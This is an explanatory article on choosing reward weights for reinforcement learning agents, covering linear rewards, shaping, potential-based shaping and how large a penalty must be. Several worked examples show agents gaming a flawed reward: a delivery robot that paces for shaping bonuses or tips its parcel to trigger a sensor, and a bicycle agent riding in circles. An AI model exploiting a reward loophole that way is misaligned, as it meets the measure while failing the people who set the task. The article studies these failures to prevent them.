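# Hand-set and learned reward weights for reinforcement learning agents

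## Reward functions as weighted sums of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in a real or simulated world. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Engineers have applied the method to board games, walking robots and self-driving cars. Somebody has to write the rule that turns events into rewards, usually by listing the outcomes that matter (the job finished, the machine wrecked, a bystander hurt), giving each a positive or negative number, called a weight, and adding up the weights of the outcomes that occur. Choosing good weights takes much longer than writing them down, because they also determine what the agent does in situations their author never pictured.

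### How an agent learns from reward

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018) defines the basic terms. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of its situation, and chooses an action. The environment, meaning everything the agent cannot change at will, returns a reward and a new state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be partly random. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes.

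*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes learning as alternating between estimating from experience how good the current policy is and improving the policy. A simple estimate is the mean of the returns that followed a given action in a given state, which approaches the expected return of taking that action there as experience accumulates. If turning left at the loading bay has led to higher average returns than turning right, the policy shifts towards turning left. Because this loop uses only the return, a policy that earns a high return in a way nobody wanted counts as a success.

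Take a delivery robot that has to carry a parcel through a simulated building to a door. Its designer has chosen five outcomes and these weights:

| Outcome | Weight | Ends the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | +10 | yes |
| Robot destroyed | −100 | yes |
| Person injured (each) | −1000 | no |
| Time-out at 200 steps | −50 | yes |
| Each step | −0.1 | no |

A 40-step delivery with no mishaps earns 10 at the door and loses 40 × 0.1 = 4 on the way, so its return is +6.

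Delivery and destruction are events in the building, but a time-out happens only because someone capped the length of an episode. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note from the maintainers of a widely used library of training environments, gives the usual reason for such caps, which is to stop an agent from wandering in circles forever. The same organisation's guide, *Handling Time Limits*, distinguishes termination, where the episode reaches an end that belongs to the task, from truncation, where a limit outside the task cuts it off. If the time limit belongs to the task, the guide adds, the agent has to observe the time remaining. The robot's limit belongs to the task because it carries a penalty, so the state has to include the step count to distinguish standing in a corridor at step 5 from standing in the same corridor at step 195.

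Many training set-ups also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. This changes the effective weights of outcomes that happen at different times. With a factor of 0.99, and seen from the first step, the +10 for a delivery on step 40 would count as about +6.8, and the −50 for a time-out on step 200 would count as about −6.8. The penalty was set at five times the size of the delivery reward, but after discounting the two are about equal in size. Knox and colleagues describe undiscounted reward as the generally accepted choice for tasks that come in episodes, although nearly all the driving papers they reviewed use a discount to help the learning algorithm. The robot's rewards have no discount.

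### Weights as exchange rates

An outcome feature is a measured fact about what happened on a step, for instance 1 if the parcel arrived and 0 if it did not. Write φ(s, a, s′) for the list of features when the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, and w for the list of weights. The linear reward function is

R(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′)

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add the products. In the order of the table, the robot has w = (10, −100, −1000, −50, −0.1). The next state s′ appears because an injury depends on how the step turns out as well as on the choice to take it. Some texts leave s′ out. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines reward on the state and action alone and lets the function return the mean over what might happen. On that definition a step through a crowded lobby with a 1% chance of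 injuring someone has a reward of −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.

The weights are the same on every step, so they come out of the sum when the rewards are added along a trajectory τ:

G(τ) = Σ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = w · Σ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = w · Φ(τ)

Here Φ(τ) is the list of summed features. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) represents a trajectory by this list alone. For the 40-step delivery, the list is (1, 0, 0, 0, 40) and the return is 10 − 4 = 6, as before. The list omits the route, the order of events and any near misses, so trajectories that differ in these respects get the same return if their summed features match.

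The ratios between the weights determine how much of one outcome offsets another. The robot's weights penalize one injury as much as ten destroyed robots or 10,000 steps, and the reward from 100 deliveries offsets that penalty. In a milder example from Sutton and Barto, a can-collecting robot gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it, so three cans offset one rescue.

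The trade-offs set by the weights apply to policies too. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) derives a policy's expected return as w · μ, where w holds the reward weights and μ holds the policy's expected feature counts. Suppose the weights are 10 per delivery, −0.1 per step and −1000 per injury. A hurried policy that always delivers in 40 steps and injures one person in every thousand trips has an expected return of 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. A careful policy that always delivers in 60 steps and injures nobody has an expected return of 10 − 6 = 4. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore choose the policy that injures people, despite the penalty of −1000 per injury. It would be indifferent between the two if the hurried policy injured two people per thousand trips.

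Expected feature counts have a practical use. Anyone who has them for a policy can work out its value under any other weights without running the simulation again, a property that the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers under the name of successor features. If the designer raises the injury penalty to −5000, the hurried policy drops from 5 to 1 and loses to the careful one. (Training afresh under the new weights may of course produce some other policy altogether.)

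The linear form can still capture non-linear effects, since a feature can itself be any non-linear function of what happened. But it goes wrong when outcomes matter only in combination. Knox and colleagues give the example of a drive that succeeds only if the car arrives without a collision. The robot's weights give +10 for a delivery even if the robot injured someone on the way. A designer who thinks such a delivery is worth nothing would have to replace "delivered" with "delivered and nobody hurt", and the state would then have to record earlier injuries.

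### Rescaling and shifting the reward

Since the return is w · Φ(τ), multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. As Shi and Knox (2026) explain in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, only the direction of the weight vector matters, so n weights involve n − 1 free choices, or four for the robot's five weights. Setting the delivery weight to 1 and the others to −10, −100, −5 and −0.01 would not change which policy is best, though the size of rewards can still affect how smoothly training goes. An injury penalty of −1000 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the other weights.

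Adding a constant to the reward on every step, by contrast, adds the constant times the number of steps to the return. This is harmless only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, and the robot's trajectories vary in length. The table below compares the two changes on five of them.

| Trajectory | Return | All weights × 10 | +0.5 on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery in 40 steps | 6 | 60 | 26 |
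| Delivery on step 199 | −9.9 | −99 | 89.6 |
| No delivery, time-out | −70 | −700 | 30 |
| Destroyed on step 20 | −102 | −1020 | −92 |
| Delivery in 40 steps, one injury | −994 | −9940 | −974 |

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change how the behaviors rank. After adding 0.5 to the reward at every step, loitering until step 199 and then delivering ranks first, and standing still until the time-out ranks above a prompt delivery. The ranking changes because every step already has a feature with weight −0.1, so the addition raises that weight to +0.4 without changing the other four, and the weight vector then points in a different direction.

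*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a small grid world in which an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so it does best to get there in as few steps as possible. If the reward per step becomes +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. The paper also uses a delivery task in which a van receives +50 for reaching its destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and −1 for each step on ordinary road. Some cells hold a coin worth +1 that never disappears. The coin at best cancels the −1 for the step, so the van gains nothing by driving back and forth over it. If the coin were worth +3, driving onto it and back off would earn 3 − 2 = +1 each time, and with no limit on steps the van would do best by never arriving.

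Adding a constant c to every reward does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends, provided future rewards are discounted. Sutton and Barto set this as an exercise, in which the constant raises the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. In a task with episodes, the same shift can change the best policy. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. The shift changes the rewards for continuing but leaves that zero in place, so it changes how continuing compares with finishing.

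A constant added to the reward at every step also matters when rewards are learned. A common method compares the summed rewards of two equally long stretches of behaviour, so the constant adds the same amount to both sums and cancels. Knox and colleagues conclude that no number of these comparisons can reveal the constant, even though it may determine whether the agent finishes its task. One remedy, from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), is to include the steps after the episode ends in the data, each with a reward of zero, which gives the learned function a fixed reference point.

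### Where the weights come from

The weights mostly come from the designer's judgement. Knox and colleagues reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars and asked the research teams how they had chosen them. All eight teams that answered had written a linear reward function and then adjusted its weights or features by hand until the trained agent behaved acceptably. The sample is small and covers one field, but Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is common elsewhere.

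People can also supply data from which an algorithm learns the weights, instead of choosing the numbers themselves. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng observe that a driver may be unable to write down how different aims should trade off but able to show it by driving. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from such demonstrations. In preference learning, used by Shi and Knox and by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, someone judges which of two trajectories is better, and an algorithm looks for weights that agree with the judgements. Traditionally, these methods learn only the weights. The designer still chooses the features, and data about the weights cannot make up for a missing feature.

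The last option is to have an optimiser set the weights. The designer can set a limit, such as one injury in 100,000 trips, and have the training algorithm raise the injury penalty while the policy exceeds it. This kind of penalty is a constraint multiplier. Alternatively, a search procedure can try many sets of weights, train a policy on each, and keep the set whose policy does best on a separate score. Somebody still has to choose the limit or the score. Search also overlaps with hand-setting, because a researcher who repeatedly trains a policy, watches it and adjusts a weight is running a slow search with their own impression as the score.

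### Outcomes and shaping

All five of the robot's weights apply to outcomes. Designers often add shaping rewards too, which encourage behaviour they expect to lead to good outcomes. A bonus for every metre the robot gets closer to the door would be a shaping reward, since nobody wants a parcel to be near a door for its own sake. Shaping rewards are attractive because they give the agent some guidance long before its first delivery.

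Sutton and Barto advise against shaping rewards, which are added to guide an agent towards its goal. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may learn to capture them even when this loses the game. Knox and colleagues give a useful test for doubtful cases. If the weights are right, an agent that gives up some of one true outcome for more of another improves the total, but an agent that gives up a true outcome for more shaping reward increases its return while worsening the total the designer cares about. The reward in one driving paper they reviewed penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give room to an erratic pedestrian. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes one safe form, potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

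The robot's −0.1 per step could be either an outcome measure or a shaping reward. If delay harms a waiting recipient, the penalty measures an outcome, and its size should match that harm. It may instead have been added because early versions of the robot were slow. Without the penalty or discounting, deliveries in 40 and 190 steps both return exactly 10, so the return doesn't favor the faster route. The designer should decide which purpose the penalty serves before training starts, because a shaping reward can be adjusted when learning stalls, but changing the penalty for a real delay to help the algorithm learn changes the task.

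## Choosing which outcomes to reward or penalise

A designer can ask what each feature is for, as with the robot's −0.1 per step. Shi and Knox build a procedure on that question. The designer describes the task in ordinary words, asks why each objective matters, finds a measurable variable for each answer, and cuts the list down to the set that is easiest to measure and still covers every objective. The designer fits the weights afterwards. Shi and Knox present the procedure as theory and report no agents trained with it, so the case for it rests on the reasoning behind each step.

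### From objectives to measurable variables

The first list of outcomes can be long and untidy. For a car, Shi and Knox start with entries such as "avoid traffic", "avoid construction", "avoid tolls" and "drive smoothly". The designer then asks why each entry matters. Traffic and construction matter because they cause delays, tolls because they cost money, and a smooth ride because passengers dislike a rough one. The designer keeps asking until the answers are outcomes that matter in themselves. This shortens the list and gives the agent some freedom. For example, a car meant to save time may drive through traffic when that is the quickest way.

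To check that nothing is missing, the designer can go through the people affected. Knox and colleagues name passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators, among others, for a self-driving car. The delivery robot affects the recipient, the sender, its owner and anyone in the corridors. Its list might look like this:

| First objective | Why it matters | Measurable variable |
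|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | The recipient gets the parcel | Parcel handed over |
| Take a short route | The recipient waits less | Steps taken |
| Keep clear of people | Nobody gets hurt | People injured |
| Stay away from the stairs | The owner keeps a working robot | Robot destroyed, repair bill |
| Don't shake the parcel | The contents arrive whole | Contents broken |

The last row is new because none of the robot's five weights covers the condition of the parcel, so a box of glass that arrives broken still counts as a full delivery. The table leaves out the time-out because it harms nobody.

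Suitable variables can be hard to find. Shi and Knox require variables whose measured values can be used to approximate how well the agent met the objective. If there are none, they advise splitting the objective into more concrete parts. If a suitable measure exists but is unavailable during training, they advise measuring its causes instead. For the objective of minimising collisions, they measure peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but braking hard to prevent a crash produces a spike in both, just as a crash does. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found two driving rewards that penalise hard braking, and they warn that such penalties can conflict with safety. Counting collisions directly would avoid that conflict.

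### Dropping variables that others already cover

The list now probably holds more variables than anyone wants to measure. Shi and Knox shorten it using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. They define a selection as covering a variable if it contains that variable, or if the variable has causes in the graph and the selection covers all of its direct causes.

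Suppose that rough floors and knocks against walls both jolt the robot, and that jolts break the contents and run up the repair bill. The designer estimates the cost of measuring each variable in days of work:

| Variable | Direct causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rough floor | none | 4 |
| Knocks against walls | none | 2 |
| Jolts | rough floor, knocks | 3 |
| Contents broken | jolts | 20 |
| Repair bill | jolts | 8 |

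Measuring the broken contents and the repair bill directly would take 28 days. Measuring rough floors and knocks would take 6 days, and measuring jolts alone takes 3. Measuring only knocks would take even less time, but it would miss the jolts from rough floors.

Shi and Knox prove that a selection is valid exactly when it blocks every path of arrows from a variable without causes to an outcome that the designer wants to account for. Finding the lowest-cost valid selection is therefore a minimum-cut problem, the problem of severing a network at the least cost. Shi and Knox turn each variable into a link whose capacity equals its cost and give the arrows unlimited capacity, so that the minimum cut always falls on variables. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently. For designers who are unsure of the costs or the arrows, Shi and Knox offer a rougher method, which starts with the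 outcomes themselves and replaces high-cost ones with lower-cost causes until the total fits a budget.

The result depends on having the right graph. Whether a jolt breaks anything depends on what is in the box, so the graph above is missing an arrow from "fragile contents" to "contents broken". If reading the label costs 1, the cheapest selection becomes jolts plus label, which costs 4. These two features contain the right information, but a weighted sum of them cannot penalise jolts more when the contents are fragile, because the weight on "fragile" adds the same amount whatever the robot does with the parcel, and the weight on jolts is the same for glass as for pillows. As with "delivered and nobody hurt", the designer needs a combined feature, here "jolts to a fragile parcel".

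Replacing an outcome with its causes can also penalise harmless behaviour. A robot with a well-sprung tray could cross a rough floor without breaking anything, but a penalty on jolts would still push it towards a longer route. Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Saving 25 days of work may justify an exception for parcels. Replacing "person injured" with "speed near people" would be harder to justify, because the feature with the largest weight would then depend on somebody's guess about how injuries happen.

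### Missing and overlapping features

An agent receives no reward or penalty for an outcome that its reward function leaves out. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward includes progress but not the passengers' experience, and which may therefore learn to accelerate and brake violently. Such omissions are common. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues list nine driving rewards with no comfort term and find that designers consistently overlooked fuel and other running costs.

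Suppose the robot can reach the door by a smooth route of 40 steps, with a return of 6, or by a 30-step route across a cobbled yard, where the contents break on half of all trips. The yard route has a higher return, 10 − 3 = 7, and would still have it if the contents broke every time. The five existing weights offer no good remedy. Of the outcomes they cover, only the number of steps differs between the routes, so the designer would have to reward the robot for taking longer. If the designer instead adds a penalty of size p for broken contents, the yard route has an expected return of 7 − 0.5p, and the smooth route is better for any p above 2.

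Overlapping features cause a different error. Suppose the owner adds a penalty for the repair bill, scaled so that a total loss receives −100, and keeps the existing −100 for a destroyed robot. Each destroyed robot now receives −200. The penalty for one injury therefore equals that for five destroyed robots instead of ten, although nobody decided to change that ratio.

Deleting one of the two features isn't always possible. Knox and colleagues discuss a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers injured people and only the repair costs cover ordinary wear. They solve this by splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car itself, then removing the last part. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) avoids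 an overlap from the start. Following the car in front too closely makes passengers uneasy, but the paper leaves this out of its comfort term because its safety term already penalises it.

### Detectors that miss or misfire

The agent's reward depends on what a sensor or simulator code reports. Suppose the weight on injuries is −1000, but the robot's injury detector misses 40% of them at random. The average penalty per injury is then −600, and the designer can restore it to −1000 by changing the weight to about −1667. Misses that follow a pattern are a bigger problem. If the robot has contact sensors only at the front, it receives no penalty for injuring someone while reversing, whatever the weight, and it may learn to reverse through a crowded lobby.

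A detector can also fire when nothing good has happened. If "parcel handed over" means that the parcel left the tray within two metres of the door, the robot can earn the reward by tipping the parcel onto the floor. Shi and Knox recommend using several measures, chosen so that an agent can satisfy all of them only by doing something close to the real task. Here, the designer could combine the tray sensor with the recipient's signature.

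How the reward combines the signals also matters. If each signal adds 5, tipping out the parcel still earns 5. A tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim describes the same problem in a robot that earns reward for driving forward and for facing the commanded direction. Adding the terms works like a logical "or", because the robot can earn reward from either one alone, while multiplying them works like "and". For the parcel, a single feature worth +10 only when both signals fire would remove the reward for tipping. Multiplication can fail when both terms are negative, because their product is positive. In the tutorial's formula, this happens when the robot faces away from the commanded direction and drives backwards.

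### Collisions and the risk before them

Abouelazm and colleagues object that a reward using only a yes-or-no collision flag penalises a low-speed scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and scores a drive that almost ended in a crash the same as a careful one. To account for severity, the penalty can grow with the speed at impact. For near misses, they recommend keeping the collision penalty and adding a continuous risk term. This term could use the time to collision, which is the time left before two vehicles meet if neither changes course. The penalty starts when this time drops below a threshold and grows as it shrinks.

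The highway-env documentation page *Rewards* defends keeping a driving simulator's reward as simple as possible. The designers do not reward safe distances. They expect the agent to learn to keep its distance anyway, because the car in front could brake at any time.

This argument is correct about the best policy, because the expected return already includes the risk of injury. If one in every thousand passes close to a person causes an injury, a penalty of 1,000 per injury averages 1 per pass. But the agent has to learn that average from experience, and almost all close passes bring no penalty. After about 1,000 of them, the standard error of its estimate is still 1, as large as the average itself. A risk term instead gives the agent a small penalty on every close pass.

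*Balancing Progress and Safety* tested such a term on a simulated car that had to cross junctions without traffic lights. At each step, the reward applies two penalties based on whichever nearby vehicle or obstacle poses the highest risk. The first depends only on distance and falls to almost zero at a fixed clearance. The second also accounts for speeds. When the agent is behind another car, for example, this penalty uses the gap needed to stop in time if that car brakes as hard as it can while the agent is still accelerating. Together, the two penalties subtract at most 1 per step, whereas a collision subtracts between 25 and 50, depending on speed.

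Abouelazm and colleagues compared this reward with the same reward without the risk term, on three junctions that the agents had not seen in training. In the table, density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
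| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, though the agent still crashed on nearly four trips in ten in the densest traffic. In that traffic, the car also left the road more often, which offset about half of the improvement. This may be because steering away from another vehicle immediately lowers the risk penalty, while the reward has no comparable penalty for approaching the road's edge. Abouelazm and colleagues call the trade-off necessary. A designer who considers leaving the road as bad as crashing might add such a penalty.

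The risk term also overlaps with the collision penalty, which already penalises the same danger on average. Together they penalise that danger twice, and the size of the extra penalty depends on how many steps the danger lasts. Knox and colleagues found shaping, meaning rewards that give hints about good driving, in 13 of 19 published driving rewards, and they class rewards for increasing the distance to other vehicles as shaping.

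### Adding guidance without changing the goal

If the chosen outcomes give the agent too little to learn from, Shi and Knox suggest adding shaping terms from further up the causal graph. Simple bonuses of this kind can change what the agent learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in a presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

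The delivery robot develops the same fault if its designer adds +2 for every step towards the door and nothing for a step away. A direct delivery takes 40 steps and returns 10 − 4 + 80 = 86. A robot that paces until the time-out takes 100 steps towards the door and 100 away from it, and returns 200 − 20 − 50 = 130. If it paces for most of the episode and then delivers on step 198, it returns 228.2. Testers could easily miss this last behaviour because the robot still delivers every parcel.

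Each extra step back and forward earns a bonus of 2 and a time penalty of 0.2, so pacing would still increase the return with any bonus above 0.2. Knox and colleagues describe a way to catch such loopholes. The designer takes an observed trajectory, removes the unwanted behaviour with as few other changes as possible, and compares the returns. Here, removing the pacing lowers the return from 228.2 to 86, so the reward encourages pacing.

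#### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following shaping reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the robot. The potential is a single number for each state and is unrelated to Φ(τ), the list of summed features. If the robot's potential is −2 times the number of steps left to the door, a step nearer earns 2 and a step back loses 2, so pacing back and forth gains nothing and still takes time.

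The proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged takes only a few lines. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes: every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the potential of the final state is 0, the shaped return G′ is related to the original return G by

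G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every trajectory from a given starting state, and shifts every policy's expected return equally. This preserves the order of the policies and the gaps between them, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. The same holds in a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then shrinks towards 0.

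The robot starts 40 steps from the door, so Φ(s₀) = −80 and every trajectory gains 80. In the last column, the potential is 0 wherever the episode ends.

| Trajectory | Outcomes only | +2 per step nearer | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery in 40 steps | 6 | 86 | 86 |
| Pacing, then delivery on step 198 | −9.8 | 228.2 | 70.2 |
| Pacing until the time-out | −70 | 130 | 10 |

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make the learned policy worse unless the designer knows more about the environment.

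#### What happens at the end of an episode

It is easy to overlook that the potential has to be 0 in whatever state the trajectory stops, including when it stops at a step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that continue past it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can go wrong otherwise, using an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1000. From a state with potential 0, entering them earns 100 + 10γ and 1000γ respectively, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't work because the states just before the two endings can have equally misleading potentials.

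The robot's potential is 0 at the door, but not at other places where an episode might end. Suppose an open stairwell blocks the way one step before the door. Waiting at the start until the time-out returns −70, and driving into the stairwell on step 39 returns −103.9, so waiting is better by 33.9. If the designer forgets to set the potential to 0 at both endings, the destroyed robot keeps the 78 it earned on its approach and finishes with −25.9, while the waiting robot still has −70. Training would then favour driving into the stairwell. Setting the potential to 0 at both endings adds 80 to each return, giving +10 for waiting and −23.9 for driving into the stairwell, so waiting is again better by 33.9.

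#### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for any potential that meets this condition, but some potentials help learning more than others. Ideally, a state's potential would equal the expected return from that state under the best policy. For the robot in an empty building, that is 10 − 0.1d when the door is d steps away. A step towards the door then has a combined reward of 0, and a step away has −0.2, so the agent can recognise a wrong turn from a single step.

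Nobody knows these values before training, but a rough estimate can help. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on a grid where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried a potential half as large. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. They report that these potentials substantially reduced learning time.

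For the robot, the distance should follow the corridors, because a straight line to the door may run through a wall. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues likewise recommend measuring a car's progress along the road. If the designer gets the distance wrong, a potential-based reward may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy, whereas a simple bonus may change it.

Several algorithms keep an estimate of the expected return for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2011) proves that an agent whose estimates start at the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential is in effect a first guess that experience corrects. A designer who uses one of these algorithms can set the starting estimates directly instead of changing the reward.

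This guarantee covers which policies are best but does not ensure that training finds one sooner. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that earlier reports of faster learning came mostly from grid worlds and other small systems. Most successful work on robot learning has used direct shaping, which lacks this guarantee.

The designer can also use the potential-based form to warn the robot about a risk without penalising the same danger twice. If crossing the lobby carries a 1% chance of injuring someone, and an injury is penalised at −1000, the expected penalty is 10, so the designer can lower the potential by 10 throughout the lobby. The robot then loses 10 when it enters and regains 10 when it leaves, which gives it an early signal without changing the total for any route. If the 1% estimate is wrong, the robot may learn more slowly, but the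 injury penalty in the return is still −1000.

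## Setting the size of a penalty by hand

A penalty of −1000 for injuring someone may be too small, even if the reward for a delivery is only 10. Whether it is large enough depends on how much the robot gains by taking a risk, and the designer can work this out before training.

### From a penalty to an accepted risk

Suppose the robot can reach the door in 40 steps through a busy lobby, where it injures one person with probability q, or in 90 steps through an empty basement. The basement route returns 10 − 9 = 1. The lobby route returns 6 if all goes well and −994 if someone gets hurt, so its expected return is 6 − 1000q. The two routes are equal when

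6 − 1000q = 1, which gives q = 5/1000 = 1/200

This value of q is the indifference point, and an agent that maximises the reward takes the lobby whenever the risk is below it. The agent will therefore injure up to one person in every 200 trips to save 50 steps. For a fleet making 10,000 trips a day, that is up to 50 injuries a day.

The same calculation works for any gamble with a good and a bad ending and a certain alternative:

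accepted risk = (good − alternative) / (good − bad)

where each word stands for a return. It is more useful run backwards, starting from the risk. An injury changes nothing else about the robot's trip, so good − bad is simply the size of the penalty, and

size of penalty = (good − alternative) / accepted risk

A designer who will accept one injury in a million trips to save 50 steps needs a penalty of 5/0.000001 = 5,000,000. The robot's weight is too small by a factor of 5,000.

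The risk the agent accepts also depends on the alternative. The table shows three alternatives: a detour of 5 steps, a detour of 50 steps, and waiting at the start until the time-out, which gives a return of −70.

| Injury penalty | To save 5 steps | To save 50 steps | To avoid a time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 13 |
| −100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
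| −5,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 66,000 |

The last column is worth checking before choosing a penalty. If the lobby is the only way to the door, the original robot sets off even when it expects to hurt someone on one trip in 13, because the penalty for a time-out is so large. With the largest injury penalty, it stays put unless the risk is below 1 in 66,000. That penalty also makes one injury count as much as 50,000 destroyed robots instead of ten. The designer may want this, but should choose it deliberately.

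As with close passes, the agent still has to learn about the risk from experience. If the lobby route injures someone once in a million trips and training lasts 100,000 trips, there is a 90% chance that no injury happens during training. In that case, the agent learns the same thing it would have learned with no injury penalty.

### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting shrinks a late injury penalty, just as it shrinks a time-out penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of −1000 that arrives 200 steps later counts as about −134 when the agent chooses an action.

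Suppose a robot on a longer shift can gain 5 immediately by leaving a trolley in a dark corridor, where someone may trip over it 200 steps later. With an injury penalty of −1,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, the delayed injury counts as only −134, so the robot will leave the trolley there if the risk of injury is below 5/134, or about 1 in 27. For an immediate injury, the limit would be 1 in 200. The designer could restore that limit by raising the penalty to about −7,460, but an immediate injury would then have more than seven times its intended weight. No single weight suits harms with very different delays. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 works better, since at 0.999 the delayed penalty still counts as −819.

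### What published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on the driving rewards in their review. They studied ten of the 19 papers closely and organised the work into eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward function. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Question | Result for the driving papers |
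|---|---|---|
| 1. Shaping | Does the reward contain hints about how to drive? | 13 of 19 did |
| 2. Preference order | Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Indifference points | Is the accepted risk tolerable? | 0 of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| 4. Loopholes | Does it encourage bad behaviour seen in trained agents? | No catastrophic cases; one car kept to the centre of a race track when another line was faster |
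| 5. Missing features | Does it leave out an outcome people care about? | No count |
| 6. Overlapping features | Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers tune it until the agent behaved? | 8 of 8 teams that answered |
| 8. Incomplete description | Did the paper leave out part of the problem? | 9 of 10 did |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for the reward functions in nine of the ten papers, and seven of those functions gave the crashing car the higher return.

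The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how a hand-set penalty can be too small. According to Knox and colleagues, it gives +1 for each metre of progress and −0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancels out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre route gets 500 for distance and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane, for a return of 501. A car that stays parked gets 0. The collision penalty would have to exceed 501 to make crashing worse than staying parked. To make driving worse than staying parked whenever the risk exceeds one crash in a million trips, the penalty would have to be about a billion.

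Two reward functions passed the second check, one for crossing junctions and one, called LeTS-Drive, for driving through crowds. Their estimated returns give the following accepted risks:

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Accepted risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% |

(The paper prints −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, but the formula it gives and the indifference point it reports both fit −2,342.)

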